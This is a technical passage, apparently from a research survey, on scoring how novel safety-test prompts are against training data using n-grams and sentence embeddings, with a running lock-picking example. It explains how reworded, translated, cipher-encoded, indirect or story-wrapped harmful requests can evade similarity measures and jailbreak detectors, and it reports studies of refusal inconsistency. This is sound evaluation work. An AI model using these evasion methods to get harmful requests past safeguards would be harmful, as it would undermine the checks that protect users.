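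With cosine as the similarity function, a prompt's novelty score is one minus its cosine similarity to the nearest training prompt. The score exceeds 1 if that similarity is negative. For example, the sample output in NVIDIA's *Llama Nemotron Embed 1B v2* includes a similarity of −0.05, which would give a score of 1.05 if no training prompt were more similar.

For a safety dataset, one large matrix multiplication can calculate all the dot products exactly, which makes finding the nearest training prompt straightforward. Larger collections need an index. In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched the general training data of small language models for the closest match to each model's output. They split the data into 512-token chunks, stored a normalized embedding of each chunk in an index and retrieved the 100 nearest chunks. A slower model then compared the texts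 token by token to find the best match. This kind of search can miss the true nearest text if the embeddings don't place it among the 100 candidates, and a miss makes a text look newer than it is, as with MinHash banding.

The nearest training prompt did not necessarily affect the model. In *Optimsyn*, closeness between training data and validation questions in embedding space often did not predict how much the training helped. Closeness in gradients, which indicate how an example would change the model's parameters, predicted this better. The experiments used questions about history and medicine, so the result may not apply to refusals.

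### Why scores fall as the training set grows

Because the novelty score depends only on the most similar training prompt, adding training prompts can lower it but never raise it, whether researchers compare embeddings or n-grams. The drop can be large even if nobody copies anything. Suppose a randomly chosen training prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a certain test prompt. The chance that at least one of *N* independently chosen prompts reaches it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*N*, which is 10% for 1,000 prompts, 63% for 10,000 and 99% for 50,000. If one developer had 1,000 training prompts and another had 50,000 of the same kind, the difference between their average novelty scores would therefore reflect the size of the datasets more than the tests. The content of the added prompts matters too, since thousands of new prompts about tax fraud would probably barely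 change the score of a question about locks.

Researchers can compare two training sets by drawing random samples of equal size from each and averaging the scores over many draws. This shows which set covers the area around the test prompts more densely, but it is a poor way to find copies. If a set of 50,000 contains one copy of a test prompt, a random sample of 10,000 has an 80% chance of leaving it out.

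Davydov and colleagues instead used human-written text that they knew was absent from the same data as a reference. They searched the data for matches to this text and divided the model's similarity by the average for the human text. A ratio below 1 means the model's output is less similar to the training data than new human writing is. A safety researcher could do the same with prompts from people who had no access to the training set. Both similarities would rise as the training set grew, so the ratio should depend less on the set's size. It would still depend on how closely the reference prompts matched the test prompts in topic and length.

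### Requests lost in long prompts

Encoders accept a limited number of tokens and usually drop the rest, which is called truncation. This can remove T from W, the 300-word story that contains it, before the encoder computes anything. In its audit of safety scores, *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) gives limits of 384 tokens for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 256 for its smaller relative, all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

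Every word takes at least one token, so all-MiniLM-L6-v2 drops at least the last 44 words of W. If T is the final sentence, the model drops all 11 of its words and embeds only the story. W might then look new even though it contains a training prompt. The opposite error is also possible. If the training set contained the same story with a harmless request at the end, the two prompts would have identical embeddings and W's novelty score would be 0.

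With all-mpnet-base-v2, W fits if its words average no more than 1.28 tokens each, but unusual names or heavy punctuation could easily raise that average. Even if W fits, it is more than twice as long as any text in the encoder's contrastive training, which Sentence Transformers limited to 128 tokens.

Researchers should check the token limit in the software they run. The user luciancap001 reported, in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, that loading the tokenizer for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 separately gave a limit of 512 tokens. Newer encoders largely remove the problem for prompts of this length. Qwen3-Embedding and a 1-billion-parameter encoder from NVIDIA both accept about 32,000 tokens.

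But a prompt that fits can still suffer from dilution, in which a long framing outweighs a short request. Under mean pooling, T's words supply only 11 of the 300 word vectors in W's average, or 3.7%. As a simplified case, suppose that each word has one vector, that the vectors for T average to *t* and those for the story average to *s*, and that *t* and *s* have equal length and are at right angles. The cosine similarity of W to T is then

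0.037 / √(0.963² + 0.037²) = 0.04.

If T made up half of the prompt, the same calculation would give 0.71. Real encoders will not match these figures, because attention mixes information between the request and the story before pooling, and because the embedding of a story about a burglar is unlikely to be at right angles to that of a question about picking a lock. The calculation only shows how strongly an average can favour the longer part. Jaccard similarity has the same weakness, and gave W a similarity of 0.03.

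Lee and colleagues warn that mean pooling "may dilute the important information from key phrases" and that a last-token embedding may depend too heavily on the end of the text. In that case, moving T from the first line to the last could change W's score. Their extra layer improved results on general benchmarks, but those results do not show whether it preserves the information from one sentence in a long story.

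A more direct remedy is to split W into sentences, embed each one separately and keep the highest similarity between any sentence and any training prompt. The sentence that consists of T would then have a similarity of 1. Davydov and colleagues instead take the median over the chunks of a text, which suits their question about the whole output but would hide a single matching sentence in W. With the maximum, however, a longer prompt is more likely to match something by accident because it has more sentences.

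### When unrelated prompts get high scores

Embeddings often point in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. Unrelated texts then have high cosine similarities because their embeddings share a large common component.

Suppose a share *a* of every embedding's squared length comes from this common component, and the parts specific to two texts have a cosine similarity of *c*. The full embeddings then have a cosine similarity of *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. If *a* is 0.7, two texts score 0.7 when *c* is 0 and 0.85 when *c* is 0.5. A prompt unrelated to anything in the training set would have a novelty score of only 0.3.

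A similarity cut-off chosen for one encoder may not suit another, as examples published by Sentence Transformers illustrate. With instructor-large, a question about where a yam plant stores its food scores 0.88 with a passage about yams, but also about 0.70 with each of two passages about American discrimination law. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a question about the Red Planet scores 0.61 with a sentence about Mars and 0.19 with one about photosynthesis. The irrelevant passages in the first example therefore score higher than the correct answer in the second. The two examples use different texts, so this is not a controlled comparison.

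Kadadekar measured crowding in safety data by comparing the average embedding of safe responses with that of unsafe responses. The cosine similarity between the averages was 0.825 to 0.967 with the two sentence encoders, and 0.997 to 0.999 with the internal vectors of Qwen2.5, a language model without contrastive training for embedding text. Individual responses will be less alike than the averages, because averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each one. In two of the three datasets, the safe and unsafe responses also answered the same prompts, which makes their averages more similar. Kadadekar cites earlier work that cautions against blaming every failure of embeddings on anisotropy.

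If the common component is equally large in every embedding, it narrows the range of scores but does not change which training prompt is nearest. If it is larger in some training prompts than in others, those prompts can become the nearest match for many unrelated test prompts. Researchers can remove much of the common component by subtracting the average embedding of a large collection from every embedding and normalizing again. The scores then also depend on that collection, so researchers need to use the same one whenever they compare results.

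## Why can a reworded jailbreak look new by wording but old by meaning?

N-gram measures match exact runs of words, so a few well-spaced edits can remove every match. Sentence encoders learn from pairs of texts that mean nearly the same thing in different words, so the same edits may barely change the embedding. A reworded version of a training prompt can therefore have a novelty score near 1 by wording and near 0 by embedding.

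### How a few edits break every n-gram

Changing one word breaks every n-gram that contains it, so changing every *n*th word breaks all of them. In a text of *m* words, this takes *m*/*n* changes, rounded down. T has 11 words, so three changes remove all nine trigrams. "How do you pick the latch on my neighbor's front door?" differs from T in the third, sixth and ninth words, the ninth only in its American spelling. The trigram Jaccard similarity is 0, although eight of the 11 words are the same. Breaking longer n-grams takes fewer edits. In a 300-word prompt, 23 changes can break every 13-gram and leave 92% of the words as they were.

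Even a very crude encoder would match the two prompts. Suppose it gives each word its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and represents a prompt by the average of its word vectors. The cosine similarity of two 11-word prompts without repeated words is then the number of shared words divided by 11, which is 0.73 here. A trained encoder should give a higher similarity, because it has learned that "lock" and "latch" are related and that "neighbour" and "neighbor" are the same word.

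The crude encoder would give the paraphrase P a similarity of only 0.16 to T, because they have just two words in common. An encoder can place P close to T only if it has learned that the house next door is a neighbour's house and that someone who picks a lock gets in without a key. Contrastive training on duplicate questions provides examples of this kind.

P is a semantic duplicate of T, meaning a text with equivalent content but different wording.

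### The four combinations

A test prompt can be close to T or far from it on each measure, which gives four combinations. The embedding column shows what a good encoder should do with the first example in each row.

| Shared wording | Embedding similarity | Example | What the test prompt may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" | A near-copy |
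| Low | High | P: "What is a way into the house next door without a key?" | The same request in new words |
| High | Low | "How do I pick the lock screen picture for my phone?" | A chance overlap, or a copy buried in a long text |
| Low | Low | "How do I forge my neighbour's signature?" | A new request, or a duplicate that both measures miss |

A near-copy cannot show generalization, whichever measure the researcher uses. But two prompts can be similar by both measures and still make different requests. For example, the benign twin C shares half of its distinct trigrams with T, and an encoder may well place it close to T too.

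Prompts like P can show whether a model still refuses a reworded request, but they are poor evidence that it can recognize a harm it has never seen. A researcher who measures only wording may mistake the first ability for the second.

In the third row, the question about a phone shares the words "how do I pick the lock" with T. Matching 5-grams cover 55% of it, above the cut-off of 0.3 used in *Optimsyn*. An encoder may avoid the mistake of treating it as similar to T, because attention lets "screen" and "phone" change the vector for "lock". The wrapped prompt W can fall in the same row because it contains all of T's trigrams, but the story around T can pull its embedding away. In that case the embedding is the measure that is wrong, so someone has to read both prompts to tell the two cases apart.

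Reading the nearest pair helps less in the fourth row. If T reappears in French, both measures may fail to return T as the nearest training prompt. The reader would then see two unrelated requests and wrongly conclude that the test prompt was new.

### An early demonstration with exam questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They had a language model reword questions from three subjects or translate them into Chinese. Each test used 100 pairs that matched a question with its reworded version and 100 random pairs. One method flagged pairs that shared a 10-gram. Two others flagged pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, one using a small English encoder built to match questions with answers and the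 other using a multilingual encoder.

| Method and type of duplicate | Abstract algebra (F1) | Sociology (F1) | US history (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-grams, English paraphrases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English encoder, English paraphrases | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| English encoder, Chinese translations | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Multilingual encoder, English paraphrases | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Multilingual encoder, Chinese translations | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |

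The F1 scores can be used to estimate how many duplicates each encoder found. An exact copy always has a cosine similarity of 1, so an F1 below 1 on exact copies must come from false alarms. In US history, the English encoder had an F1 of 0.980 on exact copies, which corresponds to four false alarms. If the same four random pairs were also false alarms in the other tests, the encoder found 70 of the 100 English paraphrases. The same calculation gives 99 in algebra and 98 in sociology. For the Chinese translations, it gives 10 in algebra, one in sociology and none in US history.

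The multilingual encoder found nearly all the translations but only about six of the 100 English paraphrases in US history. Yang and colleagues note that it performed poorly on this subject but do not explain why it found translations so much more reliably than paraphrases. This result is a reason not to choose an encoder by its general description.

The design of the experiment exaggerates the contrast between n-grams and embeddings. The rewording procedure produced another version whenever a check such as n-gram overlap still detected the original, so the score of 0 for 10-grams is partly a result of that selection. The random pairs were also easy to reject. It would be harder to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same narrow point, which is closer to what a safety researcher has to do.

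N-gram matching also produced false alarms. Yang and colleagues show two algebra questions that each ask whether two statements are true. The statements differ, but n-gram matching flags the questions because their four answer options are identical. Safety prompts that share role-play instructions can cause the same error.

Training on reworded test questions also raised models' scores on the original test. Llama 2 13B scored 54.8% on MMLU before this training, 85.9% after 16 passes over reworded versions of the test, and 80.9% when the training questions and options were in Chinese. Sixteen passes give a model far more exposure than one stray duplicate would, and answering exam questions is different from refusing requests. Still, these results are a good reason to treat a semantic duplicate as old even when it shares no long n-gram with the original.

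### Different subjects need different cut-offs

Yang and colleagues also compared questions within each subject and found no single similarity cut-off that worked for all subjects. A cut-off of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded questions in sociology. A cut-off of 0.4 marked many different algebra questions as duplicates. One likely reason is that algebra questions reuse a small technical vocabulary, which gives even unrelated questions similar embeddings.

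Safety datasets probably have the same problem. Questions about picking locks will resemble one another more than questions about harassment, because harassment can involve almost any situation. A researcher who uses one similarity cut-off for the whole dataset may discard new questions about locks and keep reworded ones about harassment. A test's average novelty score would then depend partly on its mix of topics.

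To avoid relying on a cut-off, Yang and colleagues built a two-step detector. For each test item, an encoder first retrieves the *k* most similar training items. A strong language model, such as GPT-4, then classifies each pair as a rewording or not. The detector had an F1 between 0.94 and 0.99 on the paraphrases and translations. With *k* = 1, it found that CodeAlpaca, a synthetic training set, contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test.

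In the second step, the language model can compare only the pairs that the first step retrieves. In the experiment with 200 pairs, the researchers had already matched each question with its duplicate, so the high scores mainly measure how well the language model recognises duplicates. In a real search, an English encoder might never retrieve the Chinese version. A larger *k* makes this less likely but gives the language model more pairs to process.

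Later work supports the criticism of standard methods. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that no single method removed more than about 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they had confirmed.

### The same contrast in text that models write

Davydov and colleagues illustrate the same effect in their study of how original a model's output is. They compared one text by a small language model with the two passages their search ranked closest in the model's general training data. Both passages contained the same information as the text. Overlap in longer n-grams did not reflect this, but embedding similarity did.

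This is a single example, and it favours embeddings because the researchers used them to find the passages. A search by shared wording might have returned passages on which n-grams did better. The wider study, which is more informative, found that the models drew on their training data over much longer stretches of text than earlier word-matching studies had reported.

The embedding search did not always rank the best match first. In over 700 cases, the token-by-token comparison that follows it moved the second-ranked passage to first. A novelty score that relies on one embedding per prompt lacks this comparison, so the training prompt with the nearest embedding may not be the best match.

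The study compares models' output with their general training data, in chunks of 50 to 500 tokens. A safety researcher compares users' requests with each other, and each request may be a single line. N-grams fail for the same reason in both settings, but the advantage of embeddings may differ in size.

### When both measures miss a duplicate

Translation is the clearest case. "Comment crocheter la serrure de la porte d'entrée de mon voisin ?" is T in French and shares no words with it. The results for Chinese suggest that an encoder trained on English has little basis for matching the two. Researchers can use a multilingual encoder or translate every prompt into one language before scoring.

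A multilingual encoder may still treat languages unequally within one prompt. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and measured how similar its embedding was to each article's. The two multilingual encoders they tested represented English articles well in every position, but represented German articles less well in later positions. A French request at the end of an English story might therefore have little effect on the prompt's embedding. However, the articles had 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each, so this imbalance could be weaker in a prompt of a few hundred words.

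A prompt encoded in Morse code or a simple cipher has no words in common with the original. The embedding model splits it into fragments that rarely appear in ordinary sentences, and its embedding will probably be closer to those of other encoded strings than to that of the original request. Both measures work again if the researcher decodes the text before scoring it, but someone has to notice the encoding first.

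Long framing can hide a request even when all of it is in plain English. It can cause truncation and dilution, but the position of the request also matters because encoders tend to give more weight to the beginning of a text. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and compared the embeddings before and after. They grouped the encoders by how they represent word order. In one group, inserting text a fifth as long as the document lowered the similarity to the original embedding to 0.819 when the text went at the beginning, but only to 0.968 when it went at the end. In the most robust group, the figures were 0.981 and 0.999.

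The researchers then shuffled the sentences of each document and still found that those placed earlier counted for more, so writers' tendency to put important information first cannot explain the result. They suspect that truncation during training causes it by giving the encoder fewer examples of later positions.

*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, the embedding of a full text had a similarity of 0.87 to the embedding of its beginning, 0.75 to that of its middle and 0.73 to that of its end. On another, the end scored slightly higher than the middle (0.78 against 0.74), but the beginning still scored much higher than both.

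The embedding will therefore probably miss T more often if T comes after the story in W than if T comes first. None of these experiments matches W closely, because the story in W is about 26 times as long as T, whereas the placeholder text was never longer than the document it was added to. Schuhmacher and colleagues propose a correction that spreads the encoder's attention evenly over blocks of text, without further training. Embedding each sentence separately is simpler and avoids the problem, as long as the request fits into one sentence.

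Among plain English prompts, indirect requests are the hardest to match. For example, someone might write, "My neighbours are away and I'd love to see their new kitchen. Shame about the locked door." A person would recognize this as a hint at the request in T, but it shares little wording with T and does not ask for anything. Splitting it into sentences would not help, because neither sentence conveys the request on its own.

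Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether embeddings capture this kind of meaning. They used seven datasets covering what a speaker implies or presupposes, the speaker's stance, and the social or political meaning of a text. A baseline that only records which tokens occur in a text averaged 62.2% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for random guessing. Smaller traditional encoders scored between 64.8% and 69.8%. Encoders built from large language models did better, with a best result of 75.2%.

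The paper attributes the small gains to training data that rewards literal equivalence and relevance. Its tasks require a label, such as a speaker's stance, and do not test whether a hint's embedding is close to that of the direct request. The results suggest that an encoder based on a large language model is better for finding indirect duplicates, though they don't show how many it would find.

### What a failure on a semantic duplicate means

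Suppose safety training covered a harm and taught the model to refuse T, a request for it, but the model still answers P. If P is equivalent to T, the model failed because of the wording, not because the harm was unfamiliar. The developer would then train it on more ways of making the same request. If the harm had been absent from the training set, the developer would need examples of that harm or a training method that generalizes better.

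A novelty score based only on wording would place P among the new prompts, and the failure would look like evidence that the model cannot handle new kinds of harm. With scores for both wording and meaning, a researcher can report failures on reworded prompts separately.

Addepalli concludes in *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts* that safety training generalizes only partly to natural prompts that are close in meaning to ones a model refuses, so the model may still answer some of them.

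The same inconsistency affects harmless prompts. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five variants of each of 2,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts. They looked for refused prompts that were close to accepted ones and scored how differently the model processed the two. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore differ greatly in how much their refusals depend on wording.

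These figures depend on the variants keeping the original meaning, and the automatic checks for this were loose. A variant needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original and a character-level Jaccard similarity of at most 0.90. T and C would pass the second check if it counts single letters, since they share 16 of the 20 distinct letters they use between them. They might easily pass the first too, even though one is about a neighbour's door and the other about the user's own. Some of the apparent inconsistency could come from variants whose meaning had changed.

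Refusals learned in training can also carry over to new wording. In an experiment in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each training prompt and left a harmless request. After safety fine-tuning that included ordinary harmless examples, a Llama 3 model wrongly refused 71.4% of these requests, up from 3.6%. It still refused 70.6% when they were lightly reworded. The rate fell to 45.4% only for versions that dropped several of the original details. The refusals therefore depended more on the content the model had seen than on the exact words, though the versions with fewer details were also shorter and more general.

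A researcher should rule out other explanations before blaming the wording. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Running T and P several times each shows whether the difference is stable. P may also sound more innocent than T, because it doesn't mention picking a lock and could come from someone looking after the house next door. A model that answers P may therefore have detected the same request as in T but treated this user as more likely to be harmless.

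## Do sentence encoders track harmful intent or only topic?

Embeddings help researchers find reworded requests because a good encoder places the paraphrase P close to the training prompt T. But the benign twin C, which asks about the user's own front door, has the same topic as T and almost the same wording. If the encoder places C even closer to T, C will get a lower novelty score than P, even though C is harmless and P repeats the harmful request.

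### The paraphrase-versus-twin test

An encoder tracks intent if a harmful prompt lies closer to its paraphrase than to its benign twin. In the door example, this means cos(T, P) is greater than cos(T, C). If it is smaller, no cut-off can classify both prompts correctly, because any cut-off low enough to count P as a duplicate of T also counts C as one.

Suppose that an encoder produced only three numbers for each prompt:

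| Prompt | Topic | Intent | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (in training) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| P (paraphrase) | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| C (benign twin) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

P has the topic and intent of T but different wording, so only its surface number changes sign. C has the topic and wording of T but a harmless purpose, so only its intent number does. Each vector has a length of √14, which gives

cos(T, P) = (9 + 1 − 4)/14 = 0.43

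cos(T, C) = (9 − 1 + 4)/14 = 0.86.

This encoder fails the test. If T is the nearest training prompt, P has a novelty score of 0.57 and C has a score of 0.14. Swapping the intent and surface weights changes T to (3, 2, 1), P to (3, 2, −1) and C to (3, −2, 1). The two similarities then swap as well, so the encoder passes.

In this simple model, the order of the two similarities depends only on whether intent or surface has the larger weight. A larger topic weight raises both similarities. If it were 9 instead of 3, the original similarities would be 0.91 and 0.98, and both prompts would look like near-copies of T. Real encoders don't have a single weight for each property, so only an experiment can show which property has more influence.

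The result also depends on how much the paraphrase changes the wording. The light paraphrase "How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" differs from T by one word, and so does C. The crude encoder described earlier, which only registers shared words, gives both a similarity of 0.91 to T, but it gives P only 0.16. It would therefore tie on the light paraphrase and fail badly on P, although it ignores intent in both cases. Researchers who run the test should report how much wording each paraphrase and each twin shares with the original. They should also not treat a 50% pass rate as chance level, because an encoder that ignores intent can score far below that when the paraphrases are heavily reworded.

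Because the test compares two similarities from the same encoder, researchers can use it on encoders whose scores cover very different ranges.

### An early study of benign twins

*Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of what safety information sentence encoders capture. It tested 11 encoders on pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. A full test would also compare harmful prompts with their own paraphrases, which the study did not do.

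One set of pairs came from XSTest. The researchers wrote unsafe counterparts for the 50 safe questions that had none. They assumed that the lower the similarity between the two prompts in a pair, the better an encoder distinguishes them.

Raw similarities would have made this comparison unfair, because some encoders give high values to any two texts. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues paired 500 prompts from a safety dataset with 500 others and calculated each encoder's average similarity, *m*. They then rescaled every similarity:

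rescaled similarity = (cosine similarity − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

An average pair of unrelated prompts now scores 0, and identical prompts still score 1. This rescaling is the earlier formula for a common component, solved for the part specific to the texts.

Similarity was lowest for pairs with homonyms or figurative language, where a word such as "kill" is harmless in one prompt and violent in the other. It was highest for questions about history and for pairs that differ in context. For example, most encoders gave a high similarity to a question about stealing a car in a video game and the same question without the game. They also barely separated a question about why Hitler attacked Poland from one about why he was right to do so.

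The researchers conclude that encoders recognize the difference in meaning between homonyms but lack knowledge of context. A simpler explanation is that encoders respond to topic. Ending a computer process and killing a person differ in topic as well as intention, whereas the two questions about stealing a car share a topic. The encoders did worst on the pairs that most resemble T and C. This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because some kinds of pair may share more wording than others.

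For a broader comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 turn each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones by changing only a small part of it. They recorded the similarity between each unsafe prompt and the closest of its safe versions. The table gives the average for each encoder on a rescaled measure, and the last column shows that average converted back to an ordinary cosine similarity.

| Encoder | Average for unrelated prompts | Closest safe version, rescaled | Closest safe version, cosine |
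|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2vec-Mistral | 0.38 | 0.571 | 0.73 |
| ST5-XXL | 0.66 | 0.596 | 0.86 |
| ST5-XL | 0.64 | 0.615 | 0.86 |
| LLM2vec-Llama3 | 0.48 | 0.625 | 0.81 |
| ST5-Large | 0.69 | 0.632 | 0.88 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.13 | 0.636 | 0.68 |
| Unsup-SimCSE | 0.19 | 0.677 | 0.74 |
| SBERT-all | 0.09 | 0.682 | 0.71 |
| ST5-Base | 0.72 | 0.682 | 0.91 |
| SBERT-paraphrase | 0.11 | 0.702 | 0.74 |
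| Sup-SimCSE | 0.19 | 0.732 | 0.78 |

If the unsafe prompts were the training set and the safe versions were the test set, the closest safe version would have an average novelty score of at most 0.09 with ST5-Base and 0.32 with text-embedding-3-large. Much of that gap comes from the encoders' different ranges of cosine similarity. SBERT-all and ST5-Base both have a rescaled value of 0.682, but their cosine similarities are 0.71 and 0.91.

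These figures probably understate how close a true benign twin would be. In the example Kim and colleagues print, GPT-4 turned a question about causing pain into questions about relieving it and changed most of the words, whereas C changes only one word of T.

Within the ST5 family, the rescaled similarity fell from 0.682 for the smallest model (110 million parameters) to 0.596 for the largest (4.86 billion). The researchers take this as a sign that larger models contain more knowledge about safety. However, a low similarity to a safe prompt does not show why the encoder separates the two. An encoder that gave every text a random vector would have a rescaled similarity of about 0, the best result in the table, but it would separate T from P just as sharply as from C. Only a comparison with paraphrases can rule out the possibility that an encoder separates texts regardless of their meaning.

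In a further experiment, the researchers measured whether encoders group unsafe prompts by type of harm, using 12 harm categories. For each prompt, they calculated what share of the 10 most similar prompts in the set belonged to the same category. They call the average of these shares categorical purity. Unsup-SimCSE had the lowest purity of all the encoders, although it separated unsafe prompts from their safe versions better than its supervised counterpart did. That separation may simply reflect sensitivity to small changes of any kind.

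Purity was highest for requests for personal information and for stereotypes, and lowest for disinformation and hate speech. Requests for personal information tend to ask for an email address or phone number, and stereotype prompts usually name a nationality, religion or ethnic group. The disinformation category includes health rumours, fake news about a business competitor and spam. Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores to this variety of topics. This again suggests that topic largely determines which prompts are close. The measure cannot separate topic from intent, because it uses only unsafe prompts. It also favours large categories, because a random neighbour is more likely to come from a large category.

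The study tested encoders available by mid-2024 on short, simple English prompts. Its results therefore don't show how newer encoders such as Qwen3-Embedding would perform, or how any encoder handles a request inside a long story like W.

### Why closeness to safe examples is a poor measure of safety

Another approach is to average the embeddings of many safe texts and treat closeness to that average as a sign of safety. Kadadekar tested this on models' responses, using two sentence encoders and the averaged internal vectors of two Qwen2.5 language models.

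The audit kept topic constant, so a score could not separate safe from unsafe responses by topic alone. From the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, it used pairs of responses to the same prompt in which human annotators had labelled one safe and the other unsafe. From the BeaverTails dataset, it used only prompts that had received both safe and unsafe responses.

The results are AUC values, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranges cover the four encoders.

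| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average safe response | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 |
| 12 simple features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 |
| Safe-minus-unsafe direction | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 |
| Trained linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 |

Similarity to the average safe response was close to useless, and it did worse than simple features such as length and punctuation with every encoder. But the same embeddings worked much better when the score used the difference between the average safe and average unsafe responses.

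Unsafe responses can score as more similar to the average safe response than safe responses do, because that average can mostly reflect the topic both groups share rather than the direction in which they differ. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, one for topic and one for safety, and the average is (0.8, 0.2) for safe responses and (0.9, 0.1) for unsafe ones. The unsafe average can be longer if unsafe responses resemble one another more, because averaging then cancels out less. Scaling the safe average to length 1 gives (0.97, 0.24). The dot product with this vector averages 0.82 for safe responses and 0.90 for unsafe ones. The unsafe responses score higher because both groups point mainly along the topic axis and the unsafe ones reach further along it.

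Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives the direction (−0.1, 0.1). Safe responses now score −0.06 on average and unsafe ones −0.08, so the safe group correctly scores higher. This always happens unless the two averages are identical, because the gap between the groups' average scores equals the squared length of the direction, here 0.02. The scores of individual safe and unsafe responses can still overlap heavily.

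The direction was much too weak to use as a filter. With a threshold set to let through 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted at most 9.5% of the safe responses in BeaverTails. Still, the result shows that embeddings contain information about safety that ordinary cosine similarity hardly uses.

Directions from the two Qwen models also separated safe from unsafe text better than those from the two sentence encoders, with AUC values of 0.716 to 0.738 against 0.668 to 0.690 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Training an encoder to recognize related texts may therefore do little to help it separate safe from unsafe ones. But the gap could also arise because the Qwen vectors have more entries and the Qwen models can process more of a long response before truncation.

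Kadadekar then measured how much topic alone can inflate results when an experiment doesn't use matched pairs. On the full datasets, a score based only on the prompt, not the response it was meant to judge, reached an AUC of 0.679 to 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On the matched pairs, the AUC fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

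The audit embedded responses rather than prompts, which limits what it implies for a novelty score. A harmful response may contain several paragraphs of detail that reveal the harm, whereas the intent of a prompt can depend on one word. A novelty score also compares a prompt with its nearest neighbour instead of an average. Still, the geometric argument applies to any embeddings, including those of prompts.

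The argument also suggests a remedy. A researcher could write benign twins for many training prompts, average the differences between the harmful and harmless embeddings, and give that direction more weight before calculating similarities. In the three-number example, the difference between T and C lies entirely in the intent number. Multiplying that number by 3 in every vector changes the similarities as follows:

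cos(T, P) = (9 + 9 − 4)/22 = 0.64

cos(T, C) = (9 − 9 + 4)/22 = 0.18.

The encoder that failed the test now passes, but this approach works only if harmful intent changes embeddings in roughly the same direction for different topics, such as locks and tax fraud. There is some evidence that safety directions transfer between datasets. When Kadadekar calculated the direction on one dataset and tested it on another, including a third dataset labeled by language models, the AUC was above chance in all 24 combinations but low, from 0.532 to 0.698.

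### Detecting jailbreaks does not require tracking intent

Good results from embedding-based jailbreak detectors may not show that encoders recognize harmful intent. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) compared detectors that use three ways of representing a prompt. One was TF-IDF, which measures wording because it represents a text by its words, with more weight on rare ones. The other two were the embedding models all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and OpenAI's ada-2.

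For each representation, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless prompts. They tested it on 269 jailbreaks shared online and 577 new ones generated by language models. Each detector's threshold kept precision above 0.99, so nearly every prompt the detector flagged was a jailbreak. At that precision, the approximate share of jailbreaks a detector caught can be calculated from its F1 score.

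| Representation | F1, known jailbreaks | Share caught | F1, new jailbreaks | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.20 | 11% | 0.41 | 26% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.76 | 62% | 0.74 | 59% |
| ada-2 | 0.85 | 74% | 0.67 | 51% |

Both embedding models did much better than word counts. But ada-2 lost about a third of its detections between the known jailbreaks and the new ones, and the ranking of the two models changed. A researcher who tested only on known jailbreaks would have chosen the encoder that did worse on new ones.

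"Known" and "new" describe whether the jailbreaks were already public, not how different they were from the detector's training data, which came from a third collection separate from both test sets. Language models wrote the new jailbreaks and many of the training examples, so the two may share a style, which may help explain why TF-IDF did better on the new jailbreaks.

The experiment cannot show that the embeddings captured intent, because topic and intent varied together. The harmless test prompts came from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, such as how old an actress is. Jailbreaks are usually longer and often contain role-play or instructions to the model. A detector could separate the two groups by topic, length or format without detecting intent. Ruling this out would have required harmless prompts with the same topics and framing as the jailbreaks.

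A classifier also uses embeddings differently from a novelty score. A random forest can learn to rely on only a few entries of an embedding, while cosine similarity uses all of them in a fixed way. An encoder could therefore support an accurate detector and still place C closer to T than P.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, tested a method closer to plain similarity, which compared each prompt's embedding with the average embedding of benign prompts and with that of harmful ones. It averaged an F1 of 0.62 across five language models and nine kinds of jailbreak, while their own method averaged 0.94.

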